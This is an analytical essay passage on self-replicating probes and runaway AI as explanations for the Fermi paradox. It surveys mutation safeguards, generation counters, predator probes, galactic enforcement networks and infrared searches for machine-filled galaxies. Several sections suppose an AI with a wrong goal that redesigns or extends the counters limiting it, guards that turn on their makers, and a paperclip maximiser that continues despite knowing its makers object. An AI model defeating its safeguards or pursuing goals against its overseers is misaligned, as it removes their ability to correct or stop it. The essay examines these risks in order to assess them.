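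An empty Milky Way protects us only from machines that start in it. If rarity is to explain why none have arrived from other galaxies, their makers must be rare across a vast number of galaxies. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates that even probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have overrun half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had launched them.

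## Would self-replicating machines really run out of control?

If nobody elsewhere can stop a runaway AI, whether it spreads depends on how its makers built it. Even in a crowded galaxy, civilisations have little need for restraint or policing unless self-replicating machines are likely to escape control. Sagan and Newman feared that a copying error would produce a machine no longer bound by its limits. Others have replied that engineers could prevent such errors, that errors would cripple the machines, or that mutant machines would consume the rest.

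All these replies are about machines that change as they multiply, but a machine can also do harm without changing. If its makers gave it the wrong goal, the first machine launched will have that goal, and so will every accurate copy. A copying error, by contrast, begins with one machine among billions, and the others may still work as intended.

### Limits built into the design

According to Wiley, Tipler answered the worry about mutation by arguing that machines, unlike evolved organisms, have designers who can plan ahead. Engineers could therefore build a probe so that a faulty copy would never start working. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number calculated from the probe's instructions, might be enough. A new copy would recalculate the checksum before switching itself on, and would stay off if the result differed from its parent's.

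A random error in a probe's instructions has about one chance in 2ᵏ of leaving a k-bit checksum unchanged. For 128 bits, that is about 3 in 10³⁹, so a mission that put one probe at every star in the galaxy would almost certainly catch every such error. But the check works only if the circuit performing it works, and it doesn't detect faults in the machine built from the instructions.

Wiley also compares probes with living cells. Covering the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even if engineers make replication no more reliable than biology does.

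About 40 per cent of people develop cancer, so the chance that any one cell division leads to it is around 5 in 10¹⁷. At that rate, a mission to every star would have about a five-in-a-million chance of producing a runaway probe.

The comparison assumes that probes can be copied as reliably as cells, but there is no particular reason to expect this. A cell divides inside a body that supplies everything it needs, whereas a probe would have to build a mine, a factory and a starship from an asteroid. If one copy in 10¹¹ went dangerously wrong, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one runaway in the galaxy. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹³. Nobody has built such a probe, so nobody can measure its error rate.

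Humanity survives even though cancer is common, because a tumour is normally confined to one body and dies with it. An escaped replicator, however, could travel to the next star and keep multiplying.

Wiley's comparison also covers only one mission, but his own estimates of how many societies launch probes, and how far they reach, imply many more copies.

| Probes launched | Copies made | Expected runaways at the rate for human cells |
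|---|---|---|
| One mission to every star | 10¹¹ | 0.000005 |
| Wiley's low estimates | 10¹³ | 0.0005 |
| Wiley's high estimates | 10²² | 500,000 |

A larger number of probes would make their absence more puzzling, but it would also make an accident more likely. To avoid one in a galaxy as crowded as Wiley's high estimates imply, copying would have to be vastly more reliable than cell division. Engineers could probably copy software that reliably, but it is much less clear that they could do so for hardware.

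### Copies that get worse

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes how probes could fail even if their instructions stayed perfect. The idea comes from ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells. Ribosomes are partly made of protein themselves, so each generation helps to build the next. If they make too many mistakes, each generation is less accurate than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally avoid this because the error rate stabilises when accuracy is above a critical level.

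A probe would use its tools to make the next probe's tools. A badly aligned cutting machine would produce slightly misshapen parts for its successor, which would cut even less accurately.

Kowald argues that sensible builders would accept this because their resources and lives are limited. Even if they abolished ageing, accidents and disease would keep their average lifespan to about 1,000 years. Probes that flew at 1 per cent of the speed of light and took 500 years to copy themselves would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. The builders would therefore care more about nearby stars, where results would come sooner and a military threat would matter more.

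Builders would therefore want probes that copied themselves quickly. Accuracy slows copying because it requires more inspections, more rejected parts and more equipment, all of which the probe has to build. With too little accuracy, though, the copy takes a very long time or never works. The fastest design lies between these extremes, and Kowald expects its accuracy to be too low to prevent an error catastrophe. Builders might add enough accuracy to reach more stars, but they would have no reason to make probes that could reproduce for ever.

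Kowald illustrates the result with a simple model. Let S be how well a probe works, n the number of generations since launch, and q the fraction of its working ability that each generation passes on:

S(n) = qⁿ

A probe can no longer copy itself once S falls to a critical level, S_d. Until then, the time needed to make a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed. As S approaches S_d, the denominator shrinks towards zero and copying takes longer and longer.

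In Kowald's example, each generation loses 5 per cent of its ability and copying stops when 10 per cent is left. The stars are five light years apart. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000, and they never reach 225 light years.

The 5 per cent loss is an invented figure, and the range depends heavily on it. The table keeps Kowald's other assumptions and changes only the loss.

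| Ability lost per generation | Generations until copying stops | Greatest distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

Probes could cross the whole galaxy if their builders cut the loss to 0.01 per cent. Kowald concedes that a design with no lasting decline is possible and claims only that nobody would want one. His explanation is therefore open to the universality objection. Lane's very long-lived societies might want probes that kept working, and so might AI builders that did not age. An intelligent probe might also notice that its tools were deteriorating and use its intact blueprints to make better ones, as human toolmakers have used crude machines to build more precise ones.

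Ordinary wear alone would not stop the spread. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, think a replicator would probably wear out or be damaged after making a finite number of copies. But if each machine made two good copies before breaking down, the number of new machines would still double every generation. By contrast, Kowald's probes die out because the copies themselves get worse.

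Kowald's prediction is nearly the opposite of Sagan and Newman's fear. A dangerous mutant would have to ignore its limits but still be able to mine, build and fly. Most random faults in a complicated machine would break it, so Kowald is probably right about the typical error. However, one working mutant could leave billions of descendants, so it could matter more than all the broken probes, which would leave none.

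### Probes that prey on each other

A mutant might also thrive by eating other probes. In a review of astrobiology, Chyba and Hand (2005) complain that theories of galactic colonisation rely too much on exponential reproduction and neglect ecology. They ask why, if self-replicating machines evolve, some would not evolve to prey on others. A food chain would develop, and the population would grow and spread more slowly.

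Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj had made much the same argument in one of the 1982 letters printed with Ornstein's article. They pointed out that another probe is a rich and convenient source of refined materials. They thought the mechanism probes used to recognise their own kind would inevitably break down, because making a system infallible would take infinite energy. The probes would then start cannibalising each other. But a probe only has to be reliable enough that such a breakdown is unlikely during its mission.

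Wiley objects that predator probes could not catch most of their prey. On Earth, prey animals rest, feed and wander, so predators can catch them. Probes fly outwards from home at full speed, and one could hardly catch another between the stars. A predator could attack while its prey stopped to make copies, but it would have to stop and copy itself too. If it stopped less often, it might overtake the prey in one direction, but probes elsewhere on the frontier would keep moving away.

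Suppose the first predator appears to the east of the home star. It may block expansion farther east, leaving what Wiley calls a "predator shadow" that the original probes never reach. But it cannot catch the probes heading west before they get to the edge of the galaxy. To confine the original probes completely, predators would have to arise independently on every side. Even then, probes from other civilisations might fill the gaps.

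*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) models predator and prey probes at 500 stars, using predator–prey equations at each star and letting both kinds of probe travel between neighbouring stars. Large numbers of prey survived under a range of assumptions about growth, resources and travel. The two populations kept rising and falling in some runs and stabilised in others. With very little travel between stars, they took 200 to 400 million years to stabilise.

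In Forgan's basic case, each star had room for 20,000 prey. Ignoring travel between stars, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, so the predators reduce the prey by 95 per cent but do not wipe them out. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how quickly such machines would breed or kill. Chyba and Hand had doubted that anyone could choose these values with confidence.

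Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* adds asteroids to their diet and a steady supply of new mutants, so the earlier equations for prey (x) and predators (y) become

dx/dt = ax − bxy − mx

dy/dt = cxy − ey + fy + mx

Here f is the rate at which predators multiply by using asteroids, and m is the rate at which mutation turns prey into predators. If f is greater than e, the predators' death rate, predators can multiply without any prey. The stable cycles disappear, the original probes die out, and the predator population grows about as fast as the original probe population would have without predators. New mutants would presumably replace those predators.

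This model does not include distance, so it leaves out Wiley's point that probes on the frontier can stay ahead of their pursuers. Predation does not stop the spread, whether or not the predators catch the original probes. A predator is a machine that has stopped recognising its own kind and eats it, so it is already out of control and should give little comfort to anyone worried about runaway machines.

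### A counter modelled on telomeres

A more direct safeguard would be to limit the number of generations. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a limit based on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, telomeres shorten each time the cell divides. After about 50 divisions, they are too short for the cell to divide again.

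Ellery would store a probe's instructions in magnetic core memory, the radiation-resistant kind used in the Apollo guidance computer, and attach a tail of blank memory cells. Before making copies, the probe would physically remove one cell from its tail, and it would build its offspring with tails of the same reduced length. When the tail ran out, the probe and all its descendants of the same generation would stop reproducing. Physically removing a cell is safer than changing a number in software, because a stray error cannot put the cell back.

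If each machine makes r offspring per generation and survives to reproduce again, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If each machine makes two copies of itself every generation, there will be about 1.6 million machines after 13 generations and about 280 billion after 24, more than the number of stars in the galaxy.

Ellery acknowledges that the weak point is letting a parent have more than one offspring. Two offspring need tails of the same length, so the parent must make both between one shortening and the next. This requires a second counter to stop the parent after two. If that counter stuck, the parent could go on making offspring without ever shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this failure to cancer, in which cells often reactivate telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. About 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours show telomerase activity.

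As a backup, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus that would activate if a probe began a third offspring. The virus would rewrite the probe's neural networks to only output their own settings, so the probe could not reproduce. Ellery adds in the editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* that safety would require several layers of protection, which nobody has yet explored.

Even if both counters worked perfectly, they would limit how far the probes could spread by short hops. Twenty-four generations produce enough machines for every star, but at ten light years a hop they would get only 240 light years from home. To cross 100,000 light years in 24 hops, each flight would have to cover more than 4,000 light years, which takes over 40,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. If the makers allowed 10,000 generations so that the probes could use short hops, the counter would no longer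 usefully limit their numbers. A generation counter is therefore best suited to a local programme, such as one confined to the stars within a few hundred light years of home.

Safeguards can also have side effects. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* considers a "kill" code that would stop a probe from gathering materials if it could no longer recognise its own kind. Linking recognition to gathering might make it easier for a single mutation to disrupt both, producing predators that ate only other probes. These predators would stop the population from growing exponentially, so the paper recommends leaving out the code.

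That advice is for builders who want their probes to keep spreading, even as mutants. Builders who fear runaway growth want the opposite, because a mutation that limited predators to eating other probes would be much less dangerous than one that let them eat asteroids too.

### Goals that were wrong from the start

None of these measures corrects a mistake in the original goal. Suppose a civilisation builds an AI to learn as much as possible about the galaxy, and the AI concludes that it should turn every planet into telescopes and computers. Its copies would be dangerous because they followed their instructions exactly, so using checksums to detect mutations would not help.

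Better copying makes this failure worse. Let f be the chance that a copy keeps its parent's goal. After n generations, the chance that a line of descent still has the original goal is

fⁿ

If one copy in 1,000 changes its goal, only about one lineage in 22,000 will keep the original goal over the 10,000 generations of a galactic crossing. If one copy in a million changes its goal, 99 per cent of lineages will keep the original. Such accurate copying is useful if the original goal is good, but it also keeps machines with a bad goal dangerous all the way across the galaxy, whereas less accurate copying might eventually break them or set them against each other.

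Kowald's builders accept that copies will degrade because they will be dead before distant probes report back. A runaway AI that wants to convert the whole galaxy would put effort into accurate copying, because it needs its descendants to keep working and to keep the same goal. It could also redesign a safeguard that got in its way. A counter that limits copying might stop a simple machine, but an AI able to build a starship could presumably extend the counter.

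It is much harder to say how likely its makers are to get the goal wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy distinguishes methods that restrict what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals, and notes that researchers generally regard restrictions as temporary at best. Ellery's counter is such a restriction. Yampolskiy says nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, and concludes that we can hope for safer AI at best, never completely safe AI.

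This does not show that control usually fails. Yampolskiy's standard is complete safety, which few technologies meet, and an AI that falls short of it might still never run away. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy gives good reason to think wrong goals are possible, but no basis for estimating what share of civilisations would lose control.

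An AI might have trouble controlling its descendants too. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that an AI would face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful one. It might therefore prefer exact copies to improved successors. Even exact copies could be rivals if their shared goal was selfish. For example, two machines that each want to keep themselves running may fight over the same power supply. An AI with such a goal might decide not to copy itself at all. An AI that wanted more paperclips, and did not care which machine made them, would not have this reason to avoid copying itself.

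### Would an intelligent probe recognise a harmful descendant?

Wiley thinks fears of runaway probes rest on a prejudice that machines must be mindless. He argues that an advanced civilisation's probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and should easily notice if one of its offspring was "severely and harmfully abnormal". If we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning the galaxy into copies of themselves, he says, we should not expect intelligent probes to do it either.

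An intelligent parent machine could catch some copying errors by inspecting its offspring, testing their behaviour and refusing to launch any that seemed dangerous. Inspection would help much less with faults that developed after launch, when the offspring might be light years away. A damaged parent might also fail to notice errors in its offspring.

The inspection could do harm if the parent probe's own goal is wrong. The probe needs a standard for deciding whether a descendant is abnormal, and the obvious standard is itself. A parent whose goal is to convert every planet into computers would approve offspring with the same goal, but might destroy one that had somehow come to value living planets, treating it as a dangerous mutant.

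Wiley assumes good goals by making the humans in the test wise as well as brilliant. Intelligence would help a probe predict what its descendants would do, but would not make it object to the result. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could understand that its makers would be horrified and still carry on making paperclips.

A probe designed to defer to its makers might ask them to approve its plans, but from 1,000 light years away, it would wait 2,000 years for an answer. If its makers had died out by then, nobody would be left to correct its goal.

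## Could anyone enforce a ban across a galaxy?

If a machine with the wrong goal escapes its makers, another civilisation might still stop it. But news of the escape can travel no faster than light, and ships sent in response would be slower.

### How late the watchers would be

Suppose a runaway replicator leaves its home star at a tenth of the speed of light, and the nearest watcher is 100 light years away. The watcher sees the launch after 100 years. If it immediately sends ships at the same speed, they reach the replicator's home star 1,000 years later. By then the replicators have been spreading for 1,100 years. If they stop only briefly to copy themselves, they have travelled about 110 light years in every direction, through a region with some 13,000 stars.

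The ships would meet some replicators on the way, about halfway between the two stars. They would never catch those heading in the opposite direction at the same speed. Let D be the watcher's distance in light years, and u and v the speeds of the ships and the replicators as fractions of the speed of light. The ships catch the replicators fleeing directly away from them

t = D(1 + u) / (u − v)

years after the launch. The table keeps the watcher at 100 light years and the replicators at a tenth of light speed.

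| Speed of the watcher's ships | Years until they catch the farthest replicators | Stars within the replicators' reach by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | Never | No limit |
| 20% | 1,200 | 17,000 |
| 50% | 375 | 530 |
| 90% | 240 | 130 |

Even the fastest ships would have to search about 130 planetary systems, and a single surviving machine could start the spread again.

A lurker, a hidden observing probe, stationed in the same planetary system half a light-hour from the launch site would see the launch after 30 minutes. Travelling at a tenth of light speed, it could reach the site five hours later. By then the replicator would have travelled about 600 million kilometres, less than the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. It would still be more than 40 years from the next star, even if that star were as close as the Sun's nearest neighbour. The lurker could also see the preparations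 and act before the launch.

A lurker that had to consult a home planet 100 light years away would wait 200 years for an answer, and by then the replicators could have reached about 100 stars. So containment requires lurkers that are already nearby when the AI appears and can attack without consulting home.

### Lane's monitoring network

Lane sketches how an old civilisation might put such watchers in place. It would send out self-replicating probes. Each would settle on a lifeless body and observe the planets within 100 light years. If a planet looked likely to produce a technological species, the probe would build a second machine and send it to spy at close range. Lane puts the builders near the centre of the galaxy and assumes the probes spread at an average of 1 per cent of the speed of light, allowing for the time they spend copying themselves. At that speed, they would reach the edge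 of the disc, 50,000 light years away, in five million years.

Lane's count of the probes is too low, however. He imagines 50 launches, with each probe sending out ten more, and says that three rounds of copying would fill the disc. The third round produces

50 × 10³ = 50,000 probes

Each probe watches a circle with a radius of 100 light years, so covering the disc's face requires at least

(50,000 / 100)² = 250,000 circles

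A fourth round would produce 500,000 probes, enough to cover the disc if it were flat. The disc is about 1,000 light years thick and has the volume of nearly 1.9 million spheres of this size, so the network would probably need a fifth round. This would hardly change the five-million-year figure, because Lane's average speed already allows for the time spent copying.

Timing is harder for the spies. At 1 per cent of light speed, a spy would take 10,000 years to reach a planet 100 light years away. Lane suggests that signs of seasonal farming could serve as a warning. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, so if a probe 100 light years away had noticed the first fields and sent a spy at once, the spy would have arrived about 2,000 years ago. If the probe had waited for signs of industry, the spy would still be nearly 10,000 years away. Lane also allows for sending a spy as soon as a planet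 shows signs of complex life, which on Earth would have given hundreds of millions of years' notice. That is much safer, but it requires a lurker at every such planet, including those that never produce a civilisation.

### Who controls the watchers?

Lane's network would itself consist of self-replicating AI, armed and spread throughout the galaxy. It would have to remain loyal for the five million years needed to deploy it, and then for as long as new civilisations might arise. A civilisation that won't build unlimited replicators because it fears losing control of them has much the same reason not to build this network.

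Let A be the chance that somebody else's AI would run away if nobody watched for it, e the chance that the network would stop it, and B the chance that the network itself would run away. If both disasters would be equally bad, the network reduces the danger only if

eA > B

Suppose two million watchers operate for a billion years, and each has the same independent chance of turning on its makers during that time. To keep B below 1 per cent, that chance would have to be below one in 200 million. A civilisation that thought it was almost alone would have a low A and little reason to take the risk.

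Here too, a civilisation can limit and audit the copying instead of giving it up, as Ivliev argues in reply to Sagan and Newman. It could also settle for machines that repair themselves from local materials without making complete copies.

Barlow describes some possible limits on probes that explore the galaxy. Each outpost would report to and take instructions from the one that founded it, up to 100 light years away. Software would cap the number of probes each factory could build and the number of generations. After the first million or so planetary systems, most new probes would carry no equipment for reproducing, which would cut the number of full replications about a thousandfold. Every century, the outposts nearest home would ask whether to continue. If they received no reply for 1,000 years, they would order all copying to stop.

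A strict limit on generations has the same drawback here as in Ellery's design. If Lane's probes stopped after five rounds of copying, they would have to reach the edge of the disc in six flights averaging more than 8,000 light years.

A guard also needs more freedom than an explorer. An explorer can shut down after its survey, but a guard has to replace itself when it wears out. If each guard lasted 10,000 years, a billion-year watch would require 100,000 successive guards at every post. Their makers could limit how many existed at once, but not the number of generations. Barlow thinks it might be wise to limit the intelligence of exploring probes, but a guard may have to outwit a superintelligent AI and build weapons to use against it.

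Barlow's rule for stopping also creates a dilemma. If the guards shut down when their makers fall silent, the ban ends with the makers, but if the guards carry on, nobody can correct them.

The guards could inspect each other, but they would have to share a post, because neighbouring posts might be 200 light years apart. Suppose each post has three guards of different designs, any two of which can overrule the third. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is about three in a million. That is much safer than relying on one guard, unless all three share a flaw.

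*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a similar problem for human expansion. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard that could overpower the colony the probe founded. The guard would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. If all the guards were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but using more designs would raise the chance that one of them was flawed and let a colony go rogue.

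The guards would also need updates as people discovered new dangers or changed the rules. Barlow warns that updates would make outposts more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

Ivliev is right that bounded, audited machines are safer than unbounded ones. But his argument is much stronger for archives and observatories than for an armed police force that must last indefinitely and defeat other AIs.

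### A galactic club

Several civilisations might instead agree on a ban and enforce it together. The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, relies on a similar agreement. It holds that other civilisations know about us but deliberately leave us alone, perhaps because we are primitive or because they treat Earth as a nature reserve. A single dissenter would end this isolation by sending us a message or spacecraft. A ban on runaway AI is slightly less fragile, since the other members could still try to stop an AI that one of them had released.

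The members would first need a reason to agree. Thomas Hair suggested that the first civilisation could pass its culture on to those that followed, because it might have the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilisation could influence the next before it developed its own customs. Let t be the time between the appearance of two civilisations, d the distance between them and c the speed of light. Forgan calculated

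H = c²t² − d²

A signal from an older civilisation can arrive before a younger one is able to listen only if the older one's head start is longer than the time light takes to travel between them. Otherwise, the younger one develops without hearing from the older. For example, if a second civilisation develops radio telescopes 10,000 years after the first and 30,000 light years away, it will have had them for 20,000 years when the first one's earliest message arrives.

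In a simple model that placed civilisations at random, H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of influence broke repeatedly. Forgan then used a more realistic set of 30 simulations of a galaxy with few civilisations. The gaps between one civilisation appearing and the next were as long as 300 million years, but the chain still broke at least once in every simulation. The chain held up less well in a more crowded galaxy, because civilisations appeared closer together in time but not correspondingly closer in space.

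In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, Forgan (2016) simulated how many separate groups civilisations would form. The earliest civilisation led the first group, and later ones joined if its signals could reach them before they emerged and while both civilisations survived. The earliest of those left out then led a second group, and so on. When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years, even 1,000 of them appearing at nearly the same time usually formed about three groups.

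For 500 civilisations to form a single club, they had to last at least 250,000 years on average. Forgan concluded that civilisations would generally need to last several million years and appear no more than a few million years apart. He thought this unlikely. He also concluded that if the galaxy did follow one rule, somebody had probably imposed it by political or military means.

### The first civilisation sets the rules

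A single civilisation could impose a ban without anyone else's agreement. In Forgan's model, one ancient, long-lived civilisation still failed to unite the galaxy, but the model drew lifetimes from a bell curve, which almost never produces a civilisation that lasts thousands of times longer than the rest. If a civilisation or its machines lasted a billion years, its signals could reach every species that arose more than 100,000 years after it began broadcasting. If it already had lurkers in place, it could enforce the ban without persuading those species.

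This is close to Lane's answer to the objection that one dissenter would end the zoo. He expects only one advanced civilisation to be active in a region at a time, and any successor to have the same motives. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) likewise suggest in *Eternity in six hours* that an early civilisation could fill the galaxy with probes programmed to stop anyone else from building their own. One decision-maker could program them all, without different species having to share the same values.

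To succeed, the first civilisation would have to finish its network before a rival started one. Suppose new civilisations appear at random, on average once every T years, and the network takes s years to deploy. The chance that no rival appears in that time is

e^(−s/T)

The table compares Lane's speed with a much faster deployment at half the speed of light, both starting from the centre of the galaxy.

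| Average interval between civilisations | No rival in 5 million years (1% of light speed) | No rival in 100,000 years (50% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | Effectively zero | 37% |
| 1 million years | 0.7% | 90% |
| 10 million years | 61% | 99% |
| 100 million years | 95% | 99.9% |

A slow network could establish control only in a galaxy where civilisations are rare. A fast one could do so in a more crowded galaxy, but a rival or a runaway AI could expand just as fast.

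If two networks did meet, each would resemble the threat the other was built to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one side's defensive measure would be an attack to the other. They think this gives every civilisation a reason to claim territory early, even territory it has no other use for. The desire to enforce a ban could therefore start a race to build self-replicating machines.

### A central power that keeps its people at home

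A civilisation also has to stop its own members from releasing replicators. The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby civilisations, argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a central government might forbid its members to settle other stars. He expects our descendants to form a strong world government to manage problems such as economic competition, overpopulation and changing values. Colonies at other stars could ignore its rules, undercut industries at home and reduce the status of the people in charge. The government would struggle to control colonies many light years away, and a single one that permanently escaped could undo its success in controlling the others.

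In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) also fears that the chance of disaster would grow with the number of independent colonies. The post lists self-replicating machines among the things that might destroy a galactic civilisation. Keeping everyone at one star avoids much of this problem, because signals cross a planetary system in hours and the authorities can watch every launch site.

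The ban would still have to work for millions of years. One reader of Hanson's essay said that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, despite the strictest emigration controls in the world, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that to zero for ever. Escaping from a planetary system requires a starship, which is much harder to hide than a person, but a single escape could be enough to defeat the ban.

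A government that kept everyone at home would have no guards at other stars, so it could restrain its own people but not other civilisations. In *UFOs*, Hanson imagines a government that makes an exception to enforce its ban. Life begins on a single planet, and rocks carry it to the young Sun and other stars forming nearby. The first civilisation to arise around these stars forbids expansion that would visibly change the galaxy, and visits the other planets that received this life to make sure later civilisations obey. Hanson is trying to make sense of UFO reports, and claims only that his story is not crazy.

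In this story, the central power worries that its representatives might be persuaded to support expansion, so it approves their plans long in advance and leaves them little discretion. Lane's lurkers, by contrast, need authority to act without consulting home. A central power has to choose between guards that can respond quickly to an unexpected AI and guards it can control closely.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe the opposite policy. They expect some groups to want to settle space and others, such as criminals or the oppressed, to want to escape. Once a group has left at close to the speed of light, nobody may be able to catch it. The dominant power's best chance of stopping such groups is to reach every destination first, by filling much of the universe with "police probes". Even if it had no wish to expand, it would have to do so to stop its own people from expanding.

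### Does defence beat attack?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how little energy and time a civilisation with advanced automation would need to start colonising other galaxies. It would first dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. The mirrors would power more mining, which would supply material for more mirrors, and the planet would be gone in 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers or lasers would then fire probes at every galaxy within reach, each carrying a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The table shows how long the swarm would take to collect the energy for these launches, and how long it would take if each replicator weighed 500 tonnes.

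| Type of rocket | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

No one has built a replicator of either size for use in space, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. But the calculation shows that an enforcer might have little time to act. A watcher 100 light years away would not see the first digging on Mercury until 69 years after the planet had been completely dismantled. A lurker in the solar system would see it within the hour and have about three decades to intervene.

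The same launchers could serve as weapons. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT. Fired from 100 light years away, it would arrive only a year after the light from its launch. A planet cannot move out of the way, so attackers who knew its position would have a large advantage.

Attackers able to devastate a civilisation on one planet may still be unable to eliminate a runaway AI that has spread through a planetary system. They would have to find every copy, including any hidden in asteroids or already on the way to other stars, because the AI would need only one to survive. Once it had built its own swarm, the AI could also draw on the full power of a star, whereas an expedition would have only what it brought or could build under attack.

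If defenders have the advantage, civilisations can feel safer at home but can do less about an AI elsewhere. Forethought points out that strong borders would not protect them from every danger. If physics allows it, a reckless civilisation might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the structure of space that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, and retaliation would be useless against it.

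An enforcer that arrived before the AI existed could have the defender's advantage. But a lurker that stayed small to avoid detection would have few weapons, while the AI might begin with the industry of a whole planet. To be sure of winning, the enforcer would need factories and power stations in the system, and these would be much harder to hide.

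## What the silence is evidence for

Machines that had consumed a galaxy would be even harder to hide than an enforcer's factories. The four positions therefore predict that searches should find different things.

| Position | Distant galaxies | The solar system | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations refuse to build unlimited replicators | None rebuilt by replicators | Perhaps a few probes with strict limits on copying | Nobody stops us building a runaway AI |
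| Civilisations police runaway AI | None rebuilt where the police succeed | Hidden lurkers | Somebody intervenes before an AI escapes |
| Runaway machines have already spread or killed | Some rebuilt, unless the machines are quiet or extinct | Dormant hunters or debris | An attack, if the machines notice us |
| Nobody else is out there | All natural | Only our own hardware | No interference |

Surveys of galaxies mainly test the third position, because the sky would look much the same under the other three. We would need nearby evidence to tell a well-policed galaxy from an empty one. Ivliev makes a similar point about peaceful expansion in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, predicting small probes and local mining rather than the harvesting of whole galaxies.

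### Waste heat from other galaxies

Machines that use starlight eventually give off the energy as heat. Astronomers call a swarm of solar collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, even if it isn't a solid shell. The swarm would absorb visible light and re-emit the energy as infrared. If swarms at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, absorbed a fraction α of a galaxy's starlight, the galaxy's starlight would dim by that fraction and the swarms would emit the same amount of energy at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. If an AI were turning a galaxy into copies of itself, α would presumably be high.

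Griffith and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies photographed by WISE, a NASA infrared telescope. They found none in which waste heat exceeded 85 per cent of the starlight. They could not set a much lower limit because ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

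Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, avoided having to separate dust from machines. They treated all the mid-infrared light from 19,617 nearby galaxies as possible waste heat and calculated the most that machines could be producing. For about 18,600 of the galaxies, this was less than 21 per cent of the Milky Way's starlight, assuming machines at 300 kelvin. If a fraction f of all galaxies exceeded that level, the chance of finding none in a sample of N would be about

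e^(−fN)

This falls to 5 per cent when fN is 3. So, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 has machines using that much energy.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can set limits but could never identify a swarm. The method also excludes galaxies whose colours suggest a bright central black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of machines could have the same colours.

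Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but in 24 wavelength bands from ultraviolet to infrared. This let them estimate how much infrared light each galaxy's own stars, dust and black hole should produce. To test the method, they added artificial swarms to the data, making 1,419 spectra in all. They could detect a swarm that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in an old galaxy that no longer formed stars, but in a dusty spiral like ours the swarm had to use about 20 per cent. They could explain the light from every real galaxy without a swarm. They concluded that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

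These surveys are good evidence that galaxies full of hot, energy-hungry machines are rare, but they could not detect a civilisation like ours. Curtis and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity's solar panels in space give off about 40 megawatts of heat. Even if every star in a small patch of a neighbouring galaxy had a civilisation at our present scale, their combined heat would be 10¹⁷ times too faint to detect. A few lurkers per planetary system would also go undetected.

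The limits also treat each galaxy as a separate trial. If machines can cross between galaxies, neighbouring galaxies will tend to be overrun or spared together. Thousands of untouched galaxies near our own may then amount to only a few independent observations.

### Small machines in the solar system

Searches for probes near Earth are at a much earlier stage. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, asked how confident we can be that a place contains no probe one to ten metres across. Let s be the share of the place that people have searched closely enough to find one. Starting from even odds, the chance that there is no probe after an unsuccessful search is

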